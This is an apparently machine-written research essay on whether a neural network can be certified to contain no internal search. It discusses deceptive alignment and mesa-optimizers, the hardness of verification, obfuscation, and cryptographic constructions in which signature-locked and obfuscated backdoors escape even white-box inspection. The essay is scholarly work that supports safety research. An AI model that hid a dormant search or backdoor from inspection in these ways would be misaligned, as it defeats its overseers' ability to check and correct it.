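# Cryptographic obfuscation, undetectable backdoors and certifying that a neural network contains no search

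## What it would mean to certify that a network contains no search

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but its code reveals as little as possible about how. A backdoor is a planted change in a program's behaviour that appears only when an input carries a secret trigger. Cryptographers studied both in ordinary software before turning to neural networks, the layered arithmetic programs that training produces from data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors in certain simple kinds of network so that no efficient inspection finds them, even if it reads every weight. The proof assumes that particular mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

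AI safety researchers would like to examine a trained network and certify that it contains no search, meaning no internal process that generates candidate actions or plans, scores them and picks one. If a backdoor can escape every efficient inspection, a search might too. But the cryptographic theorems concern networks that an adversary built, while the safety question mostly concerns ordinary training, where the training is gradient-based and nobody tampers with the data, code, random numbers or weights. Applying the theorems to ordinary training takes some care, and the first step is to define exactly what is being certified.

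### Why anyone wants the certificate

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the standard account of the worry that a trained network may itself run a search. Training is a search through possible settings of the weights for ones that do well on an objective the programmers chose. The network it finds may be a collection of reflexes, or it may run its own search with its own criterion. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and its criterion the mesa-objective.

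No one specifies the mesa-objective directly. Training keeps whatever criterion scores well on the training examples, and more than one can. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Searching for doors and searching for red things score equally well in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a network that searches for red things will navigate just as competently, but to the wrong place. The case that worries them most is deceptive alignment, in which the network models the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end, until training is over.

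A network certified to contain no search would avoid this problem because it would have no mesa-objective to go wrong. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that if developers can prevent mesa-optimizers, they might not need to align them. Rubi Hudson's essay *searching for searching for search* adds that conclusive evidence of no search would imply that the network generalizes less well, which could make deception less likely.

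It is less clear how much the certificate would be worth. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but concede in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into selection, which can try out many candidates and compare them, and control, which steers a single course as a thermostat does. The 2019 account by Hubinger and colleagues covers selection and leaves out control, and Demski doesn't find that choice obviously right. A network could therefore be correctly certified as containing no search and still push the world steadily in some direction. The certificate would still rule out one well-described danger, which is much more than anyone can rule out now.

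Deceptive alignment connects this question to backdoors. The Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats a deceptively aligned network as a special kind of backdoored network, because it matches a well-aligned network on ordinary inputs and differs from it on a few. The post also notes that deceptive alignment arises from ordinary training, whereas an adversary plants a backdoor.

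### In the weights, in use, or only in appearance

From here on, "search" means a computation inside a network that generates candidates, scores them against a criterion and selects one. Evan Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that the 2019 definition was deliberately "very mechanistic". He reasoned that once a system chooses its output by checking many options against a criterion, that criterion has become a kind of objective, and we want to know what it is.

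A small controller illustrates what the definition covers. It receives one of 16 situations, numbered 0 to 15 by how cold a room is, and must choose one of eight heater settings, numbered 0 to 7. The right setting *a* for situation *s* is the one that makes 2*a* closest to *s*, with ties going to the lower setting.

Four versions of the controller give the same answers in all 16 situations. The first searches by computing the score −|*s* − 2*a*| for all eight settings and keeping the best. In situation 9 the scores are −9, −7, −5, −3, −1, −1, −3, −5, and the tie between settings 4 and 5 goes to 4. The second reads row *s* of a 16-row table containing the answers 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on up to 7, 7. The third is a shortcut that a trained network might learn, writing *s* in binary and dropping the last digit, so that 9, or 1001, becomes 100, which is 4. The fourth could contain both the table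 and the scoring routine, with a gate (a check that decides whether the routine runs) that stays closed in all 16 situations.

| Controller | Search in the weights | Search in use on typical inputs | Behaviour looks optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores all eight settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads a 16-row table | No | No | Yes |
| Drops the last binary digit | No, though some would argue | No | Yes |
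| Table, plus a scoring routine that never runs | Yes | No | Yes |

Behaviour alone does not distinguish a network that searches from one that doesn't. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but optimizes nothing, because its designer did the optimizing. One can invent an objective that fits what any object does, even a brick, so a good fit is not evidence of search.

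Watching which parts of the network are active on typical inputs works better. It would expose the controller that scores all eight settings, but it would pass the one with the dormant routine. This matters because a mechanism that is inactive on ordinary inputs and runs on rare ones is just what deceptive alignment would look like. "Contains search" is therefore best taken to mean that the weights contain a search routine, whether or not it runs. Under this definition, a certifier must refuse a network even if its scoring routine is dead code that no input could ever reach. Exempting dead code would require proving that the gate never opens, which is hard.

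The shortcut row is the doubtful one. Hudson points out that even a thermostat can be described as searching over the options "up" and "down", and that a network with a fixed number of layers can only approximate an open-ended search, by stacking heuristics. Search and heuristics then lie on a continuum. Hudson tries to write a definition that covers every algorithm people call search, and judges the result useless for finding search in a real network. Any narrow definition, however, risks missing the kind of search that the network runs. Hubinger and colleagues also admit that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists, but they are sure that a model that learns the correct output for each input separately, as a lookup table does, is never a mesa-optimizer.

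This vagueness is a serious problem for someone building a detector. It matters less for an impossibility argument, which can use two clear cases, a textbook search and a plain lookup table. If no certifier can tell those two apart, defining the cases in between more precisely will not help.

### The certifier and its two error rates

A certifier is an algorithm that examines a network and either accepts it as free of search or declines to. Its acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a network without search, and its false acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a network with search. Both rates depend on the distribution from which the networks are drawn.

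Neither rate means much alone. Suppose a certifier accepts 90% of search-free networks and 88% of networks with search. Someone who thought a network was equally likely to contain search or not should, after seeing it accepted, put the chance of search at 0.88/(0.90 + 0.88), or 49.4%, barely below the original 50%. A stricter certifier that accepts 60% of search-free networks and 1% of networks with search would bring the same person down to 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6%, but it would also reject 40% of search-free networks.

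Cryptographers measure this with the distinguishing advantage, which is the difference between a test's acceptance rates on two distributions. The first certifier has an advantage of 0.02 and the stricter one has an advantage of 0.59. A certifier that accepts everything or accepts nothing has an advantage of zero.

The advantage a test can reach may depend on how long it can run. An efficient test runs in time polynomial in the size of the network and in the security parameter *n*, a number that sets how strong a cryptographic scheme is, often through the length of its keys. An advantage is negligible if, for every positive polynomial *p*, it is below 1/*p*(*n*) once *n* is large enough; 2^−*n* is the usual example. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable when no efficient test has more than a negligible advantage. They are statistically close when no test, however slow, has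 more than a small advantage. For distributions *P* and *Q*, the best advantage any test can reach is half the sum of |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)| over all outcomes *x*.

Two distributions can be computationally indistinguishable even when they are statistically far apart. Consider a generator that stretches a random 2-bit seed into a 4-bit string. It can produce at most 4 of the 16 possible strings, so a test that checks whether a string is one of these accepts every string from the generator and at most a quarter of truly random strings, which gives it an advantage of at least 0.75. For a generator that stretches 128 bits to 256, the same test has an advantage of at least 1 − 2^−128, but carrying it out by trying every seed takes about 3.4 × 10^38 attempts. If the generator is secure, no shortcut exists, and its strings are computationally indistinguishable from random ones.

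If networks with search are computationally indistinguishable from networks without it, any efficient certifier that accepts 90% of the search-free networks must also accept 90% of those with search, give or take a negligible amount. It can lower its false acceptance rate only by accepting fewer search-free networks.

The certifier's access to the network matters as much as its running time. With black-box access, it can choose inputs and observe only the network's outputs. With white-box access, it can inspect the full architecture and all the weights. The heater controllers compute the same function, which sixteen queries determine completely, so a certifier with black-box access has zero advantage in distinguishing the table from the search, even with unlimited time. Any certificate about search in the weights therefore requires white-box access or some other source of information about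 how the network was made.

Goldwasser and colleagues use the same two terms to describe the power of whoever is looking for a backdoor, rather than the power of the attacker. They also define undetectability relative to a specific training algorithm. The backdoored network must be computationally indistinguishable from networks drawn from the clean distribution, which is what that algorithm produces when run honestly. A backdoor that is undetectable relative to one clean distribution may therefore be detectable relative to another.

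### Undecidable problems, hard problems and problems made to be hard

Claims that nobody can verify an AI system often rely on Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s that no algorithm can decide a semantic property for every program, unless all programs have the property or none do. A semantic property is one that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose that a program that never answers lacks the property. Given any program *M* and input *i*, one can write a new program that first runs *M* on *i* and, if that finishes, behaves like some program that has the property. The new program has the property exactly when *M* halts on *i*, so a method for deciding the property would also decide halting, which Turing showed to be impossible.

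*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to the question of whether an arbitrary AI model always satisfies a given standard of conduct, then explains why it does not cover ordinary networks. A feed-forward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, always halts. If its input has *L* bits, one can run it on all 2^*L* inputs and check each answer. This takes 16 runs for the heater controller and about 2 × 10^90 for a 300-bit input. The problem is therefore decidable, but this method is infeasible for large inputs.

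Rice's theorem also does not apply because it covers only semantic properties, and "contains search" is not one, since the table and the search compute the same function. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) draws sweeping conclusions from the theorem but notes that it does not cover structural properties, which the paper sets aside on the ground that safety is about what a system does. Anyone who wants to rule out search has to consider them. Properties outside the theorem can still be undecidable. For example, a direct argument from halting shows that no algorithm can decide whether a general program ever enters a given internal state. For a finite network and a precise definition of search, though, a certifier could in principle check every group of neurons on every input.

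Undecidability returns when a network runs in a loop. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that if the output of a network only four neurons wide is repeatedly fed back as input, with no limit on the number of rounds, then whether it ever reaches a given region is undecidable. The construction stores an unlimited memory tape in the digits of a single number, which requires exact arithmetic. Real chips have fixed precision, so for the networks people actually run, the result is better evidence that the question is difficult than that it is impossible to decide.

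For a single pass through a network, the obstacle to certification is computing time. The basic question in verification, called reachability, is whether any input in an allowed set leads to an output in a given set. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in earlier proofs that this problem is NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for it would therefore give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether any such method exists is the open question of P versus NP.

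The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "*x* or *y* or *z*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y* − *z*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. "Not *x*" is 1 − *x*. The sum of these expressions over *m* clauses equals *m* only if the assignment solves the puzzle. Further gadgets handle inputs between 0 and 1.

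To extend this to the dormant routine in the heater controller, we put the scoring routine behind the gate and have the gate open when the total reaches *m*. The search then runs on some input if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so an exact and efficient test for dead code would solve every puzzle of this kind.

The problem stays hard even for quite simple networks. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and a single output are enough to make it hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies deep, very narrow networks and finds the problem NP-complete at a width of four neurons and solvable in polynomial time at a width of one. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, look harder still. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies a simplified kind in which each attention step reads from exactly one position, and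 proves that deciding whether two of them are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete, which is far harder than NP-complete. The same paper reports substantial practical progress in verifying feed-forward networks, while transformers remain largely out of reach.

A certifier might instead examine the network's internal parts. Circuit discovery, a branch of interpretability research, looks for a small set of neurons that accounts for a behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard many versions of this task are for multi-layer perceptrons, the plain feed-forward design that also forms part of every transformer. Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on one known input is NP-complete. If the circuit must match on all possible inputs, the question takes the form "is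 there a circuit such that for every input...", which puts it in a class called Σ₂ᵖ that most theorists think is harder still. Some looser versions are easy. For example, a polynomial-time method can find a circuit that works on a given input, along with one neuron whose removal breaks it, but the circuit may contain any number of unnecessary parts.

Even a perfect answer to these queries would not amount to a certificate. In the controller with the dormant routine, the table alone is a circuit that suffices for all 16 situations, and finding it reveals nothing about the scoring routine beside it. A certificate that the network contains no search would have to cover everything the circuit leaves out. The circuits are also not very stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that those found by one method for transformers change markedly when researchers merely paraphrase the prompts.

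These hardness results all concern the worst case. If P differs from NP, any efficient method must fail on some networks, but the results don't establish whether those networks resemble the ones that training produces. A certifier that failed only on networks contrived from logic puzzles would still be very useful. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have an internal structure that makes circuits easier to find, though they think the evidence so far is against it.

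Cryptography needs something stronger than worst-case hardness, because someone must be able to produce hard instances on purpose. Half of all whole numbers are even, for example, so it is often easy to find a factor of a number picked at random. But anyone can multiply two large random primes, and if factoring is hard in the way cryptographers assume, nearly every such product resists efficient attack, while the person who made it knows the factors. The equivalent for networks is an efficient procedure that tosses a coin to decide whether to output a network with or without a hidden part, such that no efficient test can guess the coin noticeably better than chance. A test with distinguishing advantage *δ* guesses right with probability at most 1/2 + *δ*/2, so when *δ* is negligible the test does barely better than chance on typical draws. A worst-case theorem shows only that some network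 defeats the test. Ordinary training also draws networks at random, from a distribution that nobody designed to hide anything, and neither Rice's theorem nor NP-completeness settles how often those networks are hard to certify.

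## Program obfuscation and the hiding of how a function is computed

The heater controller that searches and the one that reads a table have very different code, so a certifier with white-box access should be able to tell them apart. Obfuscation aims to prevent this. An obfuscator is an efficient, randomized compiler that turns a program into another that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. Cryptographers mostly state the theory for circuits, which are programs built from logic gates with a fixed number of input bits. The theory also covers any feed-forward network that runs at fixed precision, because such a network is equivalent to a circuit.

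### The ideal that no obfuscator can meet

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, which they first presented in 2001, defined an ideal called virtual black-box obfuscation. Under this ideal, anything that people can efficiently work out from the obfuscated code they could also work out by running the program on inputs of their choice. Formally, for every efficient test *A* that reads the obfuscated circuit *O*(*C*), there must be an efficient simulator *S* that knows only the size of *C* and can query it, such that for every circuit *C*

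|Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*)) = 1] − Pr[*S* outputs 1 after querying *C*]| ≤ *ε*(|*C*|),

where *ε* is negligible and |*C*| is the size of *C*. This covers only yes-or-no questions, which makes it a modest demand. If an obfuscator met it for all circuits, a certifier reading obfuscated code would do no better than one with black-box access.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can make every program reveal only what a black box would. Their proof relies on the fact that anyone holding a program's code can feed it to another program, which is impossible with a black box. Let *u* and *v* be random *k*-bit strings. Program *C* outputs *v* on input *u* and zeros on every other input. Program *D* takes a program as input, runs it on *u*, and outputs 1 if the result is *v* and 0 otherwise. Anyone who holds the code of both, however scrambled, can run *D* on *C* and get 1. If *C* is replaced by a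 program that always outputs zeros, *D* almost always outputs 0. Someone who can only send queries has to guess *u* to notice the replacement. With *k* = 128, a million guesses succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10^−33.

Combining *C* and *D* with a one-bit switch that selects between them gives a single program that no obfuscator can protect. If the programs are circuits, *D* has a fixed input length, and the obfuscated *C* may be too long to fit. Barak and colleagues solve this by having *D* output an encrypted *u* and compute one logic gate at a time on encrypted bits. Anyone who has the code of *C* can then run it on the encrypted *u* gate by gate, however long the code is.

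The impossibility result for ideal obfuscation holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, makes occasional errors and needs to hide only one bit. If factoring is hard, the result also holds for constant-depth threshold circuits, whose gates switch on when enough of their inputs are on, much like simple neurons.

The theorem leaves open whether an obfuscator could hide the fact that a program contains search. The secret that leaks from *C* and *D* is *u*, which is a property of the function and so is the same for every program that computes it. Two programs that compute the same function can still differ in whether they contain search. Functions that anyone can learn completely from queries, such as the heater controller, are also trivial to obfuscate.

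### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation or iO, which compares programs with one another instead of with a black box. An efficient obfuscator *O* achieves iO if, for every efficient test *A*, there is a negligible function *ε* such that

|Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*₁)) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*₂)) = 1]| ≤ *ε*(*k*)

for any two circuits *C*₁ and *C*₂ that have the same size *k* and agree on every input. Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants*, illustrate this with two programs for *x*² − *y*². One squares both numbers and subtracts, while the other multiplies *x* + *y* by *x* − *y*. After obfuscation, no efficient test can tell which method the programmer used.

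The two programs must be the same size because a longer program generally compiles to longer code, and the length alone would then reveal which program was obfuscated. To make the sizes match, the shorter program is padded with gates that do nothing. In the definition by Barak and colleagues, the size also serves as the security parameter, so more padding gives more security.

One way to satisfy the definition is to convert every program to a standard form. Barak and colleagues suggest listing all circuits of the same size that compute the same function and taking the first in alphabetical order. Equivalent programs of equal size then become identical, so no test can tell them apart, but finding this circuit can take exponential time. A complete table of outputs is another standard form, but its length grows exponentially with the length of the input. An efficient iO compiler instead produces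 programs that differ, but no efficient test can use the differences to tell which original program was obfuscated.

A compiler that meets this weaker goal hides as much as any obfuscator can. Suppose some other compiler *O*′ hides a certain fact about a program. Applying iO to the output of *O*′ gives code that is indistinguishable from iO applied to the original program, padded to the size of that output. Any test that could detect the fact in the directly obfuscated program could therefore also detect it from the output of *O*′, after iO is applied to that output.

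### How Jain, Lin and Sahai built it

For years nobody knew whether efficient iO was possible. Earlier constructions relied on assumptions invented for the purpose, and attackers broke several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) proves that iO for all polynomial-size circuits follows from four assumptions with a longer history. Each must hold against attackers who have somewhat more than polynomial time.

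The construction starts from the table of outputs, which hides everything about how the function is computed but is far too long. Earlier work had shown that one can build full iO from an obfuscator that compresses this table even slightly, to length 2^(*n*(1−*δ*)) for an *n*-bit input and some small *δ* above zero. For *n* = 20 and *δ* = 0.1, the length falls from 1,048,576 entries to 262,144.

The compression comes from functional encryption, in which someone holding the key for a function *f* can compute *f*(*x*) from an encryption of *x* but learns nothing else about *x*. The obfuscator encrypts the program's code and publishes a key for the function that writes out the program's table. The encrypted code is shorter than the table and reveals only the table.

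But cryptographers could build suitable functional encryption only for polynomials of degree two, using bilinear maps, which allow one multiplication of hidden numbers. A technique called garbled circuits can break the table-writing function into pieces in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. These pieces are low-degree polynomials ("*x* or *y*" is *x* + *y* − *xy*, for instance), but their degree is still above two. Ragavan and colleagues recall that the first attempts used multilinear maps, which would allow more multiplications, and that all of these had been broken by 2016.

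Jain and colleagues instead split the data into a public part, which may enter the polynomial at any constant degree, and a secret part limited to degree two. In the cleaner version that Ragavan and colleagues present, the public part includes a random matrix *A* and the masked data

*b* = *x* + *As* + *e* (mod *p*),

where *s* is a secret vector and *e* is noise that is zero in nearly every position. One of the four assumptions, learning parity with noise, says that *b* looks random to anyone who does not know *s*. The evaluator computes the polynomial on *b* − *As*, which equals *x* + *e*. Because *s* is short, the secret part has room for a list of products of its entries, and with these listed in advance the polynomial has degree only two in the secret part.

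The noise makes only a few outputs wrong, since each output depends on few positions and most positions have no noise. The obfuscator arranges the corrections, nearly all of them zero, into small matrices. A matrix with few nonzero entries is the product of two thin matrices. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix with three nonzero entries factors into a 100 × 3 and a 3 × 100 matrix, so 600 numbers replace 10,000. Multiplying the thin matrices is a degree-two operation, so the functional encryption can apply the corrections without revealing where the noise was.

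The other assumptions concern learning with errors (the problem of solving linear equations that contain small errors), bilinear maps, and a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on a constant number of seed bits. The same three authors later removed the need for learning with errors, and Ragavan and colleagues weakened the assumption about the generator. A large quantum computer would still break the assumption about bilinear maps.

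### The certifier in front of obfuscated code

The definition applies to the two heater controllers, the one that scores all eight settings and the one that reads the table, once both are padded to equal size *k* and obfuscated. An efficient certifier can serve as the test *A* in the definition. So if it accepts the obfuscated table-reading controller with probability *q*, it accepts the obfuscated searching controller with a probability within *ε*(*k*) of *q*.

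This is an immediate inference from Barak and colleagues' definition, but they do not discuss search. Their closest result concerns software watermarks, which are hidden marks that leave a program's function unchanged and that the owner can later extract. They prove that if efficient iO exists, it can remove any watermark of this kind. After obfuscation, a marked program is indistinguishable from an unmarked one padded to the same size, so an extractor that still found the mark would break iO. The same argument applies to a scoring routine that leaves the outputs unchanged.

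The result limits only what a certifier can do with obfuscated programs. A certifier can still accept the plain table, reject the plain search, and reject everything that looks obfuscated. It then accepts both obfuscated controllers at the same rate, zero, as the definition requires. However, it also rejects search-free programs whose owners obfuscated them for innocent reasons, such as protecting a trade secret.

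The equal-size condition matters more as programs grow. A 16-row table is easy to pad to the size of a search, but a table for a 300-bit input would be far too large. In that case, iO is guaranteed to hide the search only if some other search-free program of similar size computes the same function. Otherwise, the certifier might infer from the program's small size that it contains a search.

### Whether the search is still there

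It is not obvious whether an obfuscated search still contains a search. Vitalik Buterin explains in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) that both the established constructions and a newer one, Diamond iO, run the program under fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone with the decryption key could presumably watch the eight scores appear. If that is enough to count as a search, the search is still running, but the certifier cannot read it.

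But if any decoding counts, one can find a search almost anywhere. A decoder that did the scoring itself would "find" eight scores even in the plain table. A stricter standard comes from a brute-force attack described in *Cryptography meets worst-case complexity* (Ilango and Lombardi, 2025). Given obfuscated code and two candidate source programs, the attacker tries every random string the obfuscator could have used and checks whether either program compiles to exactly that code. By this standard, obfuscated code contains a search if some search program compiles to it. The check is far too slow to carry out, like trying every seed of a secure generator.

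This standard fails for the alphabetical obfuscator, which turns the search and the table into the same circuit. That circuit compiles from both, and the two cases differ only in how the circuit was produced. Complexity theorists do not expect an efficient obfuscator to achieve this for all programs. With efficient iO, the code therefore usually determines which program it came from, but no efficient test can find out which. Whether a program contains search can thus be a fact about the program itself and still be of no use to the certifier.

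If two controllers give the same output on every possible input, nobody who relies on them is worse off with the one that searches. A safety researcher could therefore reasonably object that hiding search with iO doesn't matter. Deceptive alignment concerns networks that behave differently on rare inputs. For those networks, the certifier has to compare programs that compute different functions, and iO by itself guarantees nothing about such pairs.

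### Hiding a component that stays dormant

Goyal, Koppula and Waters introduced lockable obfuscation in the 2017 paper *Lockable Obfuscation*. The obfuscator takes a program *P*, a message and a lock value. The obfuscated program returns the message on any input *x* for which *P*(*x*) equals the lock value, and otherwise returns a rejection symbol. When the lock value is random and secret, the security guarantee requires the obfuscated program to be computationally indistinguishable from the output of a simulator that knows only the sizes of *P* and the message.

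It follows that a locked program is indistinguishable from an inert dummy. One can build the dummy by locking a program that always outputs zeros, with a message of zeros and a fresh random lock value. With a 128-bit lock, the dummy can open only if the lock value is all zeros, which has probability 2^−128. The simulator's output is indistinguishable from both the dummy and the real locked program, so no efficient test can tell the dummy from the real one.

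The heater controller needs a change before this can hide anything in it, because its 4-bit input gives *P* at most 16 possible outputs, and a random 128-bit lock value would almost certainly match none of them. Suppose the controller also reads a 128-bit maintenance code. The program *P* is the gate and returns this code. The message is the payload, a routine that scores all eight settings by some other criterion. The controller runs the routine if the code equals the lock value and otherwise answers from its table.

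Replacing the locked routine in this controller with the dummy gives a second controller that contains no search, even as dead code. The original contains a dormant search, and one code makes it change its behaviour, so the two controllers compute different functions. Yet an efficient certifier must accept both at nearly the same rate. This is also an inference from the definition. Testing does not help either, because trying a trillion codes a second for ten years would cover only about one in 10^18 of the possibilities.

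Goyal and colleagues proved their scheme secure assuming only that learning with errors is hard for polynomial-time attackers. The proof relies on the attacker not knowing the lock value, so it avoids the stronger assumptions needed by typical iO proofs, which go through every possible input one at a time. In concurrent work, Wichs and Zirdelis allowed the lock value to come from any distribution that makes it hard enough to guess, rather than requiring a uniformly random code. According to Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the November 2026 quantum attack published by Anthropic on certain structured lattices does not weaken systems built on unstructured ones. Plain learning with errors uses unstructured lattices.

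The lock hides the payload only until someone enters the right code, after which that person can read it. iO, by contrast, keeps hiding a program's method while the program runs. The locked box is also visible, so a certifier could reject every controller that contains one. It would lose little by doing so unless honest developers also shipped controllers with dummy boxes. The guarantee therefore holds only relative to a clean distribution in which inert boxes are normal.

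Barak and colleagues also proposed differing-inputs obfuscation, a stronger form of iO that covers programs that compute different functions. It requires that anyone who can distinguish two obfuscated programs can also find an input on which they differ, so two programs that differ only on inputs nobody can find would be indistinguishable once obfuscated. They did not show that such obfuscators exist. If they do, any efficient iO compiler would essentially be one, because iO hides as much as any other obfuscator. To handle programs that compute different functions, cryptographers more commonly combine iO with another tool, such as a pseudorandom generator that protects the point where the functions differ.

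### What obfuscation costs

Nobody can yet obfuscate a useful program with provable iO. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reports that early schemes for formulas produced an obfuscated program of size roughly *s*^10.92 for a formula of size *s*, and that later work reduced this to *s*^5. Even at *s*^5, ignoring constant factors, a formula of size 1,000 becomes a program of size 10^15. Schemes based on the work of Jain, Lin and Sahai handle all circuits, but their overhead is only guaranteed to be polynomial. Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026) puts their running time above the tenth power of the security parameter, which is 10^20 for a parameter of 100. In the second part of that series, Buterin estimates that running one would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

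Diamond iO requires much less computation but rests on newer assumptions. In *Diamond iO* (2025, revised June 2026), Suegami, Bottazzi and Park replace one of the slowest steps, the conversion from functional encryption to iO, with matrix multiplications. They estimate that this makes the step at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times faster. The step now accounts for less than 10^−31 percent of the total running time, because decrypting the functional encryption takes nearly all of it. They still describe iO as far from practical.

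A third approach, local mixing, has no security proof based on standard hard problems. It adds junk gates to a circuit and repeatedly swaps small groups of gates for equivalent ones, in the hope of hiding the original structure. Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) compares it to the design of hash functions, which people trust because they have withstood decades of attack, and calls it a risky bet given how many similar attempts have failed. A certifier might well find a weakness in code obfuscated this way, since no theorem rules one out.

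The measured figures come from Machina iO, an Ethereum Foundation team trying to implement iO. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. The heater controller also has a 4-bit input, and its whole table fits in 48 bits. The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists obfuscation for 64 bits (eight characters of text) or more as a goal and reports 10% progress toward it.

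## Backdoors locked by digital signatures and obfuscated code

Adam Young and Moti Yung formally described backdoors in cryptographic algorithms in 1997. Goldwasser and colleagues later gave the first formal definition of an undetectable backdoor in a trained machine learning model. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own records, but a random sample will almost never include the rare inputs on which a dishonest firm has made the classifier answer differently. The firm could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers which low-order digits of the requested amount to change so that the bank approves the loan.

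### What counts as an undetectable backdoor

Formally, a backdoor is a pair of efficient algorithms called Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor replaces honest training. It receives examples from the data distribution and returns a classifier *h̃* together with a key. Activate receives an input *x* and the key, and returns a triggered input *x′* such that

‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ *γ* and *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*).

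The inequality keeps the change small, under whatever distance measure suits the data. The equation means that the classifier's output, which is always 1 or −1, switches to the other value.

A hard-coded password would satisfy this definition, but anyone who read the code would find it. Undetectability separately requires that, for every data distribution, the classifiers Backdoor returns be computationally indistinguishable from those the honest training algorithm, Train, returns. The backdoor is black-box or white-box undetectable depending on which access the tests have. Either way, the backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as an honest one, because otherwise measuring its error on fresh examples would reveal the backdoor. Triggered inputs must therefore be vanishingly rare in ordinary data.

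White-box undetectability is not possible for every training algorithm. If Train is deterministic and the bank has the data and the code, the bank can rerun the training and detect any tampering by comparing the weights. An undetectable backdoor therefore requires some randomness in the honest training process.

Goldwasser and colleagues also define non-replicability, which concerns what people can learn from seeing the backdoor used. The definition compares two attackers who both have the classifier, one of whom can also ask for triggered versions of many inputs of its choice. Each tries to produce a new pair of nearby inputs that the classifier labels differently, without reusing any triggered input it was given. The backdoor is non-replicable if access to triggered inputs gives at most a negligible advantage. The comparison is necessary because many classifiers have such pairs even without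 a backdoor, known as adversarial examples, and people can often find them without any key. In the bank's case, non-replicability means that a customer who buys one cleaned profile can't use it to clean anyone else's.

### A gate that everyone can see and nobody can open

The simplest gate that Goldwasser and colleagues describe uses no cryptography. It divides the input's coordinates into *n* groups and stores a random string of *n* bits. In each group it checks whether the number of non-negative coordinates is odd or even, and it opens if all *n* answers match the stored string. A given input opens it with probability 2^−*n*, but someone who knows the string can open it by changing at most one sign per group. However, the string is stored in the network's weights, so anyone who reads them learns it.

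Digital signatures solve this problem because signing a message requires a secret signing key, while checking the signature requires only the matching verification key. In a strongly unforgeable scheme, an efficient attacker who has the verification key and has seen signatures on many messages of its choice has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair it has not seen. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and the existence of these functions is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

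The construction works for any classifier *h*. It treats the input as three parts: a main part *w*, one bit *y*, and a space *σ* long enough for a signature. With a verification key *vk*, the backdoored classifier is

*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)^*y* if *σ* is a valid signature on (*w*, *y*) under *vk*, and *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise.

The keyholder picks the answer by setting *y*, signs (*w*, *y*) and writes the signature into *σ*. With 512-bit signatures this changes at most 513 bits, however large the input is.

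The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. If an efficient algorithm could read all of *h̃* and find an input where *h̃* and *h* differ, it would have forged a signature using only the verification key. So even someone with white-box access can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, and someone with black-box access can't tell that the backdoor exists. The backdoor is non-replicable for a similar reason. A new triggered input would contain a new signature, so seeing old ones doesn't help an attacker make one. An attacker without access to triggered inputs could produce equivalent examples by putting its own verification key into the classifier and signing as many inputs as it liked.

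Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML Models* that anyone with the weights can still inspect the verification circuit directly. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the circuit, but they showed that with certain lattice-based signatures, the check fits in four layers, so it adds no depth to a network that already has four or more. They think the resulting network would look more like a naturally trained one, but they could not prove that the backdoor is undetectable.

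The payload is also visible. In this construction it is just the instruction to output (−1)^*y*, but a certifier could read even a more elaborate payload without being able to trigger it. A signature therefore protects the trigger but does not conceal a search.

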